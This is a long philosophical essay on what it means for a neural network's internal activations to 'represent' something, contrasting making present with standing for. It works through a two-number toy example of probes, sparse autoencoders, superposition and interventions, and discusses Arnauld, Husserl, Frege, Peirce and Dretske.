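# What it means for a neural network's internal state to represent something: making present and standing for

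## Two meanings of "represent", and what a network's internal states are

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Interpretability researchers study those intermediate lists to explain what a network does, and they routinely say that the numbers represent things such as a curve, the head of a dog, a famous person, or an emotion. Philosophers and psychologists argued over the word "represent" long before anyone applied it to networks, partly because it has two meanings. Most papers on networks use the word without choosing between them.

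To represent something can mean to make it present, which is to give a person or a system something to be aware of or to work with. Someone who pictures her childhood kitchen has it before her again, in a sense, and can count the chairs. It hardly matters whether the kitchen ever existed, since a novelist who invents one has it before her in the same way. To represent something can also mean to stand for it, as a lawyer stands for a client. Nobody in the courtroom sees the client by looking at the lawyer, and the two need have nothing in common. To stand for something is to signify something other than oneself, which may be absent, as when the client is at home, and which one may misdescribe, as when the lawyer has misunderstood the instructions.

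To represent something can mean to make it present or to stand for it. A photograph of a dead grandmother does both, since it shows the viewer her face and also stands for her. A zigzag road sign stands for the bends ahead without making them visible. Everyday speech can usually blur the two meanings without harm, but the difference matters for a neural network. It is fairly easy to show that one layer makes something available for the next to use, and much harder to show that what it passes on stands for anything.

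German has a separate word for each meaning. In *Representation and Deduction*, the constructivist psychologist Ernst von Glasersfeld complained that English translators usually render both *Darstellung* and *Vorstellung* as "representation". A *Darstellung* corresponds to something else, as a portrait does to its sitter. In *Piaget's Legacy*, he describes a *Vorstellung* as something that takes place spontaneously in a person's head and needs no original. He blamed the confusion on Kant's translators, who chose "representation" for *Vorstellung* although the English word by then suggested a copy. German-speaking cognitive scientists added to the confusion by translating the English term back as *Repräsentation*. He preferred "presentation", a term he took from the psychologist Mark Baldwin. One of his examples is a dream in which the dreamer is in a room but sees only a door, perhaps because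 somebody is about to come through it. The dream includes only as much of the room as its story needs, so the room has no size, windows or ceiling. It is not a poor copy of another room, because there is no original.

*Vorstellung* is close to making present. *Darstellung* is a looser match for standing for, because it suggests a likeness, and a lawyer can stand for a client without resembling them. Von Glasersfeld also made the much stronger claim that no mental state can represent an external reality, since people can compare their experiences only with further experiences. The distinction between the two German words does not depend on this claim, and the argument for it is weak when applied to networks. A researcher can examine both the photograph and the network's numbers and check whether one varies with the other. Any objection that she is only comparing two of her own experiences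 would apply equally to checking a thermometer against boiling water.

He did accept one use of the word, writing that computer scientists speak "quite legitimately" of representation when they mean the way they have coded something in a machine. For example, the number 65 stands for the letter A when a programmer decides that it does. This use covers a neural network's inputs and outputs, where people have decided that one number is the brightness of a pixel and another is the score for "dog", but it does not obviously cover the internal states between them, because training set those numbers and nobody decided what they mean.

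### A two-number example

Suppose a network sorts photographs, and one of its layers has two units, each producing one number per photograph. For a picture of a dog beside a car, the layer produces (2.0, 1.0), which is called the layer's *activation* for that picture. Real layers have thousands of units, but two are enough to show how the main tools work.

Suppose also that dogs push the pair towards (0.6, 0.8) and cars push it towards (0.8, −0.6), each in proportion to how prominent it is. These are *directions*, lines in the space of possible activations along which some property varies. The picture above then contains dog at strength 2 and car at strength 1, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when it is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property.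 Only the step from the property to the activation is linear, so whether a picture contains a dog may still be a very complicated function of its pixels.

Neither unit tracks dogs on its own. A picture with no dog and a car at strength 2.5 gives (2.0, −1.5), which has the same first number as before. In many layers, there is no reason to expect single units to be special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could scramble the space of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use for words, with an invertible matrix and undo the scrambling in the next layer's weights. The model would behave identically, but its individual units would look completely different. This is why researchers are interested in directions.

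A *probe* is a small model that a researcher trains to read a property off the activations. She records the layer's output for a thousand photographs, labels each photograph "dog" or "no dog", and fits a weight for each unit. With good data, the result might be 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. This gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 for the dog beside the car and 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 for the lone car. The idea of a dog came from her labels, and the fit alone doesn't show whether the network uses the direction these weights define.

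A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that a researcher trains, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a longer list of mostly zeros and then rebuild the activation from that list. The list might have four entries, one for dogs, one for cars, one for boats along (−0.6, −0.8) and one for trees along (−0.8, 0.6). Each entry measures the activation along its own direction and replaces a negative result with zero. The activation (2.0, 1.0) becomes (2, 1, 0, 0), from which the autoencoder can recover the original exactly. The researcher then names each entry by looking at which photographs make it positive. She also chooses the length of the list, and different lengths can yield coarser or finer sets of directions.

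Small networks can learn to fit four properties into two numbers. Elhage and colleagues trained models to compress a list of made-up properties *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx* and then recover it as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. With five properties and two numbers, the outcome depended on how often the properties occurred. When all five were always active, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs like the dogs and boats here. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers call this superposition. It causes interference. A photograph with a dog and a boat in equal strength gives (0, 0), exactly like a photograph with neither, so superposition is useful only if such combinations are rare.

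An *intervention* changes an activation while the network is running, to see how the output changes. Subtracting (1.2, 1.6) from (2.0, 1.0) removes the dog and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is what a car alone at strength 1 would give. If the network's answer changes from "dog and car" to "car", the dog direction affected the answer. A researcher can also add (1.2, 1.6) to the activation from a photograph that contains only the car. If the later layers receive nothing except this pair, they receive the same input as if a dog were in the photograph, so they must produce the same output.

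The two meanings lead to different conclusions in that last case. If the activation's function is to make a dog present to the later layers, nothing is wrong, since those layers have the same thing to work with as before. But if the activation stands for a dog in the photograph, it is now false, because the photograph contains no dog.

### Features of the task, representations of the data

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) contains an early and influential use of "represent" for hidden units, the units between input and output. It describes back-propagation, a training procedure that compares a network's output with the desired output, works out how the error depends on each weight, and shifts every weight a little to reduce the error. The procedure gives the hidden units no targets of their own, but the paper reports that after training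 they "come to represent important features of the task domain".

One of their illustrations was a network that learned two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and 12 units for relationships. Given Colin and "has aunt", the network was supposed to pick out Colin's two aunts. They trained it on 100 of the 104 such facts, in 1,500 sweeps, and it then completed the other four correctly as well. Because each person was a separate unit, nothing in the input indicated anyone's nationality or generation. Yet of the six hidden units that received the person input, one came to separate the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation and a third the branch of the family.

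It is natural to read this as standing for, since being of the older generation is a fact about Colin's relatives and one of the units seems to signify it. But *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a book chapter by the same three authors from the same year, also describes representation in another way. It says that a network without hidden units has "no internal representation" and must rely on the coding that the external world provides. It describes hidden units as adding a representation of the *input patterns* that changes which patterns count as similar. Its example is "exclusive or", a task in which the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs *a* and *b* is on. Networks without hidden units tend to give similar inputs similar outputs, but here (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are as different as two patterns can be, need the same answer. If we add a hidden unit *c* that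 comes on only when both inputs are on, *a* + *b* − 2*c* gives the right answer in all four cases. One can say that *c* represents both inputs' being on, but this only redescribes the input and refers to nothing beyond it.

By the 2010s this second way of talking had a subfield named after it. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) opens with the claim that the success of machine learning generally depends on "data representation", because some representations hide the factors that explain the data more than others do. Here a representation is a form in which to put the data. For example, the first of March is also day 60 of a non-leap year. "1 March" makes it easy to see the month, and "60" makes it easy to work out how many days remain until day 90. Going from one to the other is re-encoding, which makes the date easier to use for some purposes and harder for others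 but doesn't change what is signified. Bengio and colleagues also refer to something beyond the data when they mention the explanatory factors behind it. So the same people use both the older phrase about the task domain and the newer one about the data. They don't remark on the difference, which shows only when one reads them with the two meanings in mind.

Re-encoding is a weaker condition than representing in either sense. Every layer re-encodes its input, even one with random weights. To make something present, a layer must put it where later layers can use it, and to stand for something, an activation must be a sign of it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that machine-learning researchers sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activation a "representation". They presume that people chose the word because they took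 such patterns to encode information about something. That may be why people chose it, but the definitions do not include that condition. The glossary of *Zoom In*, a study of an image classifier by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), defines a representation as the vector space formed by the activations of all the neurons in a layer, so any network with layers has representations.

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, the philosopher of science Duede (2023) distinguishes a functional conception of representation, on which a representation is a mechanism that affects behaviour or helps to achieve a goal, from a relational one, on which a model represents a target because it resembles it, corresponds to it or denotes it. Duede thinks deep networks obviously have representations in the functional sense. He thinks it is an open question whether anything between input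 and output represents in the relational sense, so he calls the internal operations "learned transformations" to avoid assuming an answer. He concludes that a network represents its target only in the way a highly idealised model does. He groups deep networks with lattice gases rather than with linear regressions, in which nearly every variable means something specific about the target. A lattice gas is a grid of points with simple update rules that physicists have used to simulate fluid flow. It reproduces the large-scale pattern although hardly any part of it matches a part of the real fluid.

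Duede worries about a slide from one conception to the other. He cites a network that predicts the formation energy of materials. Its developers inspected the hidden layers and reported that early ones grouped the chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, while later ones captured interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge", which turned an observation about how the network arrives at its predictions into a claim that it contains knowledge of chemistry. Duede also argues that a layer does not represent the world just because it represents the layer before it. His example is a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which preserves most of the painting's visual information but represents the painting, not the orchard.

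The example is less decisive than it looks. A hiker uses a photocopy of a map to find the valley, not to learn about the original map, so it would be odd to say that the photocopy represents only the original map. Whether the last in a chain of copies represents what the original did seems to depend on how someone or something uses it. Duede's opponents therefore need to show more than that information survives into later layers, but Duede has not shown that later layers never use that information the way the hiker uses her photocopy.

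Duede's two conceptions also don't match the two meanings one for one. The relational conception is a version of standing for, applied to whole models and their targets. The functional conception covers making present, since a state that affects behaviour has given the system something to work with, but it also covers standing for. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, two of the functional theorists Duede cites, offered theories of standing for, since they appealed to what a state is *for* to explain how it comes to be about something else.

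### Vehicle, content and the word "feature"

Interpretability papers speak of "features" more often than of representations, but this word is ambiguous too, as the philosopher Iwan Williams discusses in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* He observes that in some passages of *Zoom In*, features are parts of the network, which early layers "contain" and weights connect. Elsewhere in the essay, features are things the network responds to, as when it mentions neurons for "dog related features, including heads". By contrast, the features in *Toy Models of Superposition* are mostly properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but the paper also says that curve detectors, which are neurons, "are a feature".

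Williams's remedy is a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind between the *vehicle*, the internal item that does the representing, and the *content*, what it represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the two-number example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) is a vehicle, and its content, if it has any, has to do with dogs. Whether the network represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Whether it does so with a single unit or with a direction across many units is a question about vehicles, and the two answers can vary independently. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in their classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so one vehicle seems to have several contents. They also found a layer with a neuron for cars, followed by a layer that spread the car information over several neurons that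 mostly detect dogs.

The charge of contradiction is a little harsh when applied to the papers' definitions rather than their running prose. The glossary in *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a rule that assigns one number to each input, and calls a feature meaningful if it "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input". This places the feature in the network and the property in the world, which is Williams's distinction in different words. Williams also lists the phrase "neurons in sufficiently large models" among the places where Elhage and colleagues locate features inside the network. But the phrase is the heading of a definition that says features are properties of the input, specifically those to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. That definition puts features in the input but uses neurons to pick them out,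 and Elhage and colleagues call it "slightly circular". They had considered two alternatives. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and counting only properties that people understand would exclude whatever a protein-folding network might have discovered that chemists have not.

In the paper's toy models, whether a property counts as represented depends on the length of its column in the matrix *W*, which roughly measures whether the property leaves any trace in the shorter list. These properties are random numbers that the experimenters generated. They are features in the content sense, since the model receives them as input, and the model represents them in the sense that it re-encodes them recoverably. But the numbers don't stand for anything, such as dogs or curves, that the model could be right or wrong about. When the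 same paper discusses neurons that respond to a dog's snout, "represent" also implies standing for something in the world, which column length does not measure.

Distinguishing vehicle from content does not settle whether "represent" means making present or standing for, because both meanings involve a vehicle and a content. When someone imagines a kitchen, the vehicle is whatever goes on in her brain and the content is the kitchen as it appears to her. When a lawyer represents a client in court, the vehicle is the lawyer and the content is the client. The two meanings differ in how the vehicle relates to the content. A researcher could clarify every use of "feature" in her paper, report that the vehicle is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the content is *dog*, and still leave open whether that direction is a sign of dogs or gives later layers something doglike to work with.

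Williams's definitions assume that to represent is to stand for something. He describes content as external to the model, and Williams and colleagues describe representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about external things. Someone who thinks that to represent is to make present can keep the word "vehicle" as it is, but will have to describe content differently, as what the system has before it or has to work with, whether or not anything outside the system corresponds to it.

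## The view that to represent is to make something present

When a person thinks about the sun, she has the sun in mind. Philosophers who take representing to be making present hold that she can do this without an inner picture or sign that stands for the sun. They agree that something goes on inside her when she thinks about it, but they deny that it is a sign she reads.

### Arnauld's case against stand-ins

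Antoine Arnauld, a French theologian and philosopher, defended the view in *On True and False Ideas* (1683). He was arguing against Nicolas Malebranche, a priest who also built on Descartes's philosophy. Malebranche held that people never perceive material things themselves, but only ideas that represent them, and that these ideas are in God. *Antoine Arnauld et Thomas Reid, défenseurs des certitudes perceptives communes* (Schulthess 1986) sets out three of Malebranche's reasons. First, the soul does not leave the body to look at the sun, so what it perceives must be something closer to the soul. Second, when people dream of things that do not exist, what they perceive still has properties. Only something real can have properties, so they must be perceiving an idea. Third, matter takes up space and the soul does not, and Malebranche thought the two were too unlike for the soul to perceive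 matter directly.

Arnauld answered the first argument by distinguishing two kinds of presence. A thing is locally present to someone when it is nearby, and objectively present when it is the object of her thought, which is what "objective" meant at the time. Malebranche assumed that the second kind depends on the first. But even in his own theory nearness is not enough, since he thought that the soul needs an idea to know its own body, and nothing material is closer to it than that. Arnauld concluded that distance does not prevent us from perceiving a thing, so we do not need a stand-in to overcome it. This does not strictly follow, because nearness might be necessary without being sufficient, but Malebranche still needs to explain why nearness should matter at all.

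Arnauld granted that a dreamer can perceive something when nothing outside her corresponds to it. He said that she then perceives a possible object, and that the act of perceiving does everything Malebranche had introduced a separate idea to do. This is the weaker answer, because a dreamer who sees a door has something before her, and it is hard to say how a merely possible door could be before anyone. Malebranche could fairly reply that the possible door is his idea under another name. Arnauld made a stronger objection when he pointed out that Malebranche had introduced ideas to explain how people see material things, but ended by concluding that people don't see those things.

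Arnauld kept the word "represent" but wrote that ideas represent things in quite a different sense from that in which pictures represent their originals or words represent thoughts. For an idea to represent the sun is for the sun to be objectively in the mind, and Schulthess stresses that this is nothing like having a physical copy or image there. The *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), a textbook Arnauld wrote with Pierre Nicole, makes the same contrast. It describes conceiving as "the simple view we have of things that present themselves to the mind" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Antoine Arnauld (1612—1694)*). A sign, by contrast, involves the idea of one thing and the idea of another, and its nature is to excite the second by means of the first, as Arnauld and Nicole explain in a passage on maps and pictures (excerpted on the website Aphelis). Words likewise signify objects only by way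 of ideas (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Port Royal Logic*).

Scholars disagree about what Arnauld took an idea to be. Nadler (2015), in *Arnauld, Antoine (1612–94)*, reads him as holding that ideas are the mind's perceptions. Pearce (2022), in *Thinking with the Cartesians and Speaking with the Vulgar*, argues that when Arnauld talks of ideas he does not imply that anything stands between the mind and its object. In an earlier article, Pearce proposed that the idea of the sun is the sun itself, called an "idea" because someone conceives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antoine Arnauld* reports Pearce's comparison with love. If Mary loves John, one state of affairs makes her a lover and him a beloved, and John need not change. Likewise, one state of affairs gives the mind a perception and allows the sun to be called an "idea". Nadler's reading makes the idea a vehicle,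 while Pearce's makes it a content. Both rule out a third item that the mind inspects in place of the sun.

### From Poinsot's signs to Frege's telescope

Half a century before Arnauld's book, the theologian John Poinsot called thoughts signs without treating them as inner pictures. In his treatise on signs (1632), he separated instrumental signs from formal signs. An instrumental sign works only if someone notices it first. A walker can learn from a hoofprint that an ox has passed, but only if she sees the hoofprint. A formal sign makes a thing known without first being known itself, and Poinsot's main example was a concept. Someone who thinks about oxen is thinking about the animals. She can turn her attention to her concept of an ox afterwards, but she didn't have to examine it first.

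Poinsot counted both kinds as signs because both bring to mind something other than themselves. Arnauld contrasted ideas with signs such as pictures and words, but Poinsot allowed a concept to signify an ox *by* making the ox present. If Poinsot is right, one state can represent in both senses, and someone can believe that thoughts stand for things without believing that anybody reads them.

Kant used *Vorstellung* for almost everything that can occur in a mind, including sensations, perceptions and concepts. Werner Pluhar, who translated the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1996, chose "presentation" because he thought "representation" wrongly suggests a theory on which people perceive things through stand-ins. Kant himself glossed the word with the Latin *repraesentatio*, which gives the older translation some support and shows that the translators whom von Glasersfeld blamed did not invent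 the connection. But Kant's 1772 letter to Marcus Herz supports Pluhar. In it Kant asks what grounds the relation between the thing in us that we call a *Vorstellung* and its object, which would be an odd question if the word already meant something that stands for an object. Kant also treated *Vorstellung* with consciousness as one species of *Vorstellung*, which implies that a *Vorstellung* can occur without consciousness.

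Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology (the study of experience as it appears to the person who has it), went beyond Pluhar's choice of word and gave an argument. In *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901), he attacked the theory that a perceiver has an inner image that resembles the outer thing. He argued that resemblance is not enough to make something a picture, since two matching chairs resemble each other but neither is a picture of the other. Paint on canvas becomes a picture of a woman only for someone who sees the canvas and takes it as showing her. Taking something as a picture therefore requires already perceiving it, so pictures cannot explain perception. The same goes for signs. In *Ideas* (1913), Husserl added that in perception the thing itself appears, "in person", whereas a picture or a sign refers the viewer to something else.

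This argument works well against a theory in which the perceiver looks at the image, but less well against one in which the image never appears to her and only helps cause her perception of the thing. Sighted people, for example, see by means of the images on their retinas but don't see those images.

Frege's comparison with a telescope helps to separate these roles. He held that a name has a reference, which is the thing it names, and a sense, which contains the way the thing is presented. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. In the comparison, someone observes the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the reference, the image that the lens casts inside the telescope corresponds to the sense, and the image on the observer's retina corresponds to her private idea. She observes the Moon by means of the two images.

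McCulloch (2002), in *Mental Representation and Mental Presentation*, complained that many theorists of mental representation use Frege's phrase "mode of presentation" without justifying it. He accepted mental representation, but argued that theorists need at least to supplement it with a notion of mental *presentation* that cannot be reduced to it. To see why one might agree, suppose that an office keeps two cards on Venus, headed "morning star" and "evening star". The cards differ, and both refer to the planet, but it does not follow that Venus appears in two ways to anyone. Similarly, a theory that gives a person two inner symbols for Venus still has to explain how Venus appears to her. Theorists who doubt that there is anything further to explain will think that McCulloch has only restated the problem of consciousness. They may be right, but in that case their theories explain standing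 for and do not explain making present, in the sense that concerned Frege's observer.

### The regress argument

John Locke held nearly the opposite view to Arnauld's. In a passage quoted in *Spur des Zeichens*, a German study of the history of signs, he reasoned that the things the mind contemplates are not themselves present to the understanding, so something else, a sign or representation, must be present in their place. Even here, signs do not do all the work. The sign has to be *present* to the understanding, and Locke did not suggest that a second sign makes the first one present. The argument from regress starts from that point:

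1. Suppose that a person can perceive a dog only by way of an inner state that is a sign of the dog.
2. A sign achieves nothing until someone notices it and takes it as a sign, as the walker does with the hoofprint.
3. So something inside the person must notice the inner sign and take it as a sign of a dog.
4. If nothing can notice anything except by way of a sign, this inner reader needs a second sign, which is a sign of the first.
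5. The second sign needs a reader too, and so on without end, so nobody ever perceives a dog.
6. But people do perceive dogs. At some point, therefore, something must be present without a sign, and it may as well be the dog.

In *Intention (Doing Away with Mental Representation)*, Garfield argues by asking why anything would need to present the children again if they are already in front of him, and to what that second presentation would be present. He thinks the obvious place to stop the regress is at its root, but admits it is less obvious how to do so without losing the explanations that inner representations seemed to offer.

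The last step does not follow from the others. The regress has to stop somewhere, but it could stop at one inner sign of which the mind is directly aware, as Locke seems to have held. The argument does show that reading signs cannot be the whole explanation of how things come to be present.

The usual reply rejects the third step. A state inside a system can guide what happens next without anything noticing or understanding it. Garfield quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's example of groups of neurons whose activity tracks the position of a rat's head. Clark counted this activity as a coding of head position, partly because other groups of neurons, such as those that control movement, use the information in it. Those other neurons don't need to understand what a head is. Daniel Dennett made the same reply more generally. A theorist can start with a clever inner reader, as long as she then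 breaks its job into smaller jobs for stupider readers, and continues until a simple mechanism could do each one.

The reply is easy to check in a neural network. In the two-number example, a dog beside a car produced the activation (2.0, 1.0). Suppose that a unit in the next layer adds 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with zero. It outputs 1 for the dog beside the car and 0 for the lone car, whose activation was (2.0, −1.5). If the network answers "dog" whenever that output is positive, it sorts the two pictures correctly. The unit does only arithmetic, and nothing has to read the two numbers as a sign of a dog. The last layer produces the answer, and no further reader comes after it.

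The reply fully explains how a system gets from a picture to the right answer, but it doesn't establish that the activation is a sign. A key's shape guides the levers of a lock, which understand nothing, and few people would say that the shape stands for anything. Clark's neurons and the pair (2.0, 1.0) may differ from the key in ways that matter, but later stages use all three, so something more than use is needed to make a state stand for something, and the reply doesn't supply it.

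The reply also does not help explain how anything comes to appear to someone, which was the question that bothered Husserl and McCulloch. According to the reply, the activation need not present the dog to anybody. Husserl would have taken this as a concession, since he held that nothing is a sign unless someone takes it as one. Clark would have disagreed, because he counted a state as a representation by how the rest of the system uses it. Much of this disagreement is about which phenomenon should be called representation.

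Garfield regards mental representation as a metaphor taken from photographs and maps, which people use when the original is out of reach, and he would rather retire the metaphor than redefine the word. Still, his treatment of imagination gives one of the more concrete accounts of what making present might involve. In experiments by Shepard and Metzler, people judged whether two patterns of blocks matched, and the time they took was proportional to the angle through which one pattern had to turn. Many psychologists concluded that people rotate an inner picture. Garfield objects that someone who watches real blocks turn simply sees them, and that imagining the blocks draws on many of the same brain processes as seeing them. He suggests that if anything is presented a second time, it is the *seeing* rather than the blocks.

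On this account, making an absent thing present means reproducing some of the effects it would have if it were present. The closest parallel in the two-number network is the intervention that adds a dog to the activation for a lone car. This affects the later layers as a real dog would, even though there is no image of a dog.

### Present to a subject, or available to later layers

"Present" can mean that something appears to a conscious subject, or that a later part of a system can make use of it. In people the two usually go together, which is why the older authors could mostly leave them unseparated. They may come apart when someone drives to work on autopilot, a case that McCulloch mentions while noting that its interpretation is controversial. The red light makes her brake, so it was available to whatever controls her foot. Whether it appeared to *her* is harder to say, and she may have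 no memory of it. (The philosopher Rick Grush uses "presentation" in yet another way, for states that depend on current contact with what they concern.)

If presence means presence to a subject, then an activation makes a dog present only if the network, or something in it, is aware of a dog. Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions cannot establish this by themselves, because a network that was aware of nothing could give the same results. A researcher with other grounds for thinking that a network is conscious might reasonably use these tools to work out what it is conscious of, but without such grounds she is not entitled to say that anything appears to it.

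The second meaning requires much less. A state makes a property available to later layers when what those layers compute depends on the property by way of that state. Suppose that the only unit in the next layer computes 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. It gives 1.0 for the dog beside the car and also for the car alone at the same strength, because a dog adds nothing to this sum, however prominent it is. A probe on the earlier layer would still detect the dog at strength 2, but the state doesn't make the dog available to later layers, because nothing they compute depends on it.

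With evidence of this kind, a researcher can say that one layer makes the difference between pictures with and without dogs available to the next, or that the answer "dog" depends on a certain direction, but not yet that the network believes there is a dog or that the activation is true or false. She also has to be careful with the word "dog". If later layers respond in exactly the same way to huskies and wolves, the information available to them is "husky or wolf", whatever labels she used for the probe. A state can also put something into effect, such as hostility in the network's output, which is different from making hostility available for later layers to use.

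Availability is so common that one might object to calling it representation. The bent metal strip in a thermostat makes the temperature available to the switch, and the brightness of a single pixel is available to nearly every layer of an image classifier. The objection is fair when someone presents it as a discovery that a network has representations in this sense. It has less force against specific claims, such as the claim that one layer makes the number of people in a photograph available while the layer before it leaves that number implicit in the pixel values. Such a claim could be surprising and could turn out to be false.

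Availability also differs from the philosophers' view more than the shared vocabulary suggests. For Arnauld, the sun itself is present to the mind, whereas later layers receive numbers that can be the same with or without a dog. But his treatment of error fits the weaker meaning fairly well. He thought ideas are never false in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on him, someone who feels a pain and locates something just like it in her hand has a perfectly clear idea of pain, and her mistake lies in the judgement she adds. Similarly, if anything in the network with the artificial dog is false, it would be the answer "dog" rather than the altered activation, which only gives the later layers a possible dog to work with.

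Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, offers for analysis the statement that when an agent thinks about a thing, the representation makes the thing present inside the agent, and so the thing may breach the agent's boundary. Taken literally, this is false of a dog, which stays outside the agent. Arnauld would have said that the dog is inside objectively but not locally. The statement makes good sense on the availability reading, because something with some of the thing's effects does get inside, and those effects can matter. For example, a woman who rehearses a car salesman's pitch in her head may talk herself into buying the car, even though the salesman never came near her.

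### Computational phenomenology

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) make the fullest attempt to apply this tradition to neural networks. They oppose the idea that networks encode representations of external things, where a representation is "a symbol that stands for an entity of the world". They trace this idea to the Turing machine, whose builder decides what each mark on the tape means. In their account, their opponents, whom they call cognitivists, transferred this arrangement to the mind, which has no builder to assign the meanings. When networks learned to solve tasks without anyone assigning symbols to their hidden units, they say, cognitivists supposed that the networks had learned the symbols for themselves, though they might have concluded that computation does not require representation.

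Beckmann and colleagues object most strongly to a version of this view in which people experience only a model that their brains generate. They cite the neuroscientist Chris Frith's slogan that he perceives his brain's model of the world, not the world itself. This is close to Malebranche's theory, with the brain in place of God. Arnauld's complaint applies to it, because a model introduced to explain how people perceive the world leads to the conclusion that they don't perceive it.

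It is less clear that engineers hold this theory. Beckmann and colleagues find it throughout the field, including in a textbook that says the brain "thinks in terms of edges and contours". They also point to a much-cited article that describes networks as discovering the representations they need for classifying data, but that description fits re-encoding just as well. An engineer who says that a layer has learned a better representation may mean only that its numbers make the classes easier to separate, which does not commit her to a theory of perception.

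Beckmann and colleagues do consider a technical use of the word. An engineer can take the activations from the second-to-last layer of a trained network, call them an *embedding*, and feed them to another network for a new task. They reply that an embedding belongs to one image and not to a general property, that nobody can recover the image perfectly from it, and that it is a representation for the engineer who chose to use it. The first point doesn't account for directions. The pair (2.0, 1.0) belongs to one photograph, but the direction (0.6, 0.8) is the same for every photograph with a dog in it. The second demands more than representation requires, since a map represents a valley even though nobody can reconstruct the valley perfectly from it. The third is true of the new task, but the last layer of the original network was using those activations before any engineer extracted them.

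Their own proposal is a dialogue between descriptions of lived experience and the workings of networks, setting aside for now what cognition physically depends on. One of its first results addresses researchers' worry that they cannot break a network's operations down into explainable steps. Beckmann and colleagues answer that lived experience should lead us to expect this opacity, because people cannot say how they do many of the things they do, such as recognising a friend's face at once.

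The comparison may well give engineers better words for what networks do than "symbol" and "world model", but it cannot show that anything is present to a network as the friend is present to the person who recognises her. Phenomenologists can describe the experiences they start from because they have them, and nobody has a comparable description of what happens in a hidden layer. Digestion is also opaque to the person digesting, so shared opacity is weak evidence of any deeper similarity.

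## The view that to represent is to stand for something

Philosophers who hold that to represent is to stand for something usually begin with signs, such as hoofprints and weathercocks, rather than with what happens when someone thinks or perceives, as Arnauld and Husserl did. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce spent forty years trying to define a sign. In his best-known definition, from about 1897 and printed in the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994), a sign is "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". It creates a further sign in that person's mind, which Peirce called the interpretant. When a walker looks at a weathercock and thinks that the wind is westerly, the weathercock is the sign, the wind is its object and her thought is the interpretant. Peirce needed the words "in some respect" because the weathercock stands for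 the wind's direction but not for the wind's temperature.

Peirce kept revising his definition of a sign, as Robert Marty's chronological collection of the versions shows. In 1873 he set three conditions. A sign must have qualities that distinguish it from other things. It must have a real physical connection with its object, as a weathercock has with the wind that turns it. And it must address a mind that interprets it as a sign. In a draft letter of 1905 he withdrew his earlier idea that a sign takes the place of its object, writing that "a sign is not a substitute". He thought that attorneys and legislators fit the definition badly, because people expect them to change the situation of those they represent, whereas a sign leaves its object as it was. So a lawyer is only a rough model of standing for, and a weathercock is closer to an activation, which cannot change the photograph that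 caused it.

The word "somebody" in Peirce's definition is a problem because, if an activation needs a reader before it can be a sign, the regress argument threatens again. Peirce accepted an endless series of signs, though he added that the later ones need only be possible, and in 1902 he wrote a definition that does not mention human thought. Later philosophers tried harder to explain representation without a reader. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, described the aim as completing the sentence "R represents S if and only if C" without using any word like "means" or "refers" in C. He rejected resemblance because a tiger resembles its picture as much as the picture resembles the tiger, and the tiger does not represent the picture. Causation runs in one direction, and it also singles out one tiger, since only one tiger made a particular set of tracks even if many look alike.

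### Carrying information

Fred Dretske tried to explain the real connection between a sign and its object in terms of information. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) says that a signal carries the information that something is so when the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is some petrol left only if the gauge never gives that reading when the tank is empty. The definition allows for what a receiver already knows, but the information is there even if nobody reads the gauge.

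Engineers measure something related, *mutual information*. It is based on uncertainty, or entropy. If the possible values of a property X have probabilities p, its entropy is H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.6. The mutual information between X and a signal Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. It is zero when the signal and the property are independent.

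Dretske didn't identify a signal's content with this quantity, which averages over all the signals a channel might carry. He pointed out that there is no meaningful average of the information that his grandmother had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married.

Dretske insisted on a probability of exactly 1 because he wanted a perfect copy of a copy to carry whatever information the original carried. With a lower threshold, information could be lost along a chain of good copies. If each of two links is 91 per cent reliable, the chain may be only about 83 per cent reliable. On his definition, a good enough photograph of a painting of an orchard can carry information about the orchard, regardless of Duede's claim about what it represents.

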